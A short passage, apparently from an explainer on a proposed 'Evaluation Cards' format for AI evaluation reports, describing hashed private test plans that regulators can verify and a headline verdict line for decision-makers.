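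Test plans can stay secret too. According to the proposal on Manifund, *Evaluation Cards* mentions publishing a hash of a private plan. A hash is a short code computed from the file. Anyone who later sees the plan, such as a regulator, can recompute the hash to check that nobody has altered the text.

Finally, many directors and ministers want a yes or a no. The first line of the format gives them one and states the most important exception, so a reader who stops there still learns that X2 should not work unsupervised on safety research. Sometimes the honest answer is "we can't tell", which readers may find frustrating. They would still have to decide, but they would know that the tests had not settled the question.
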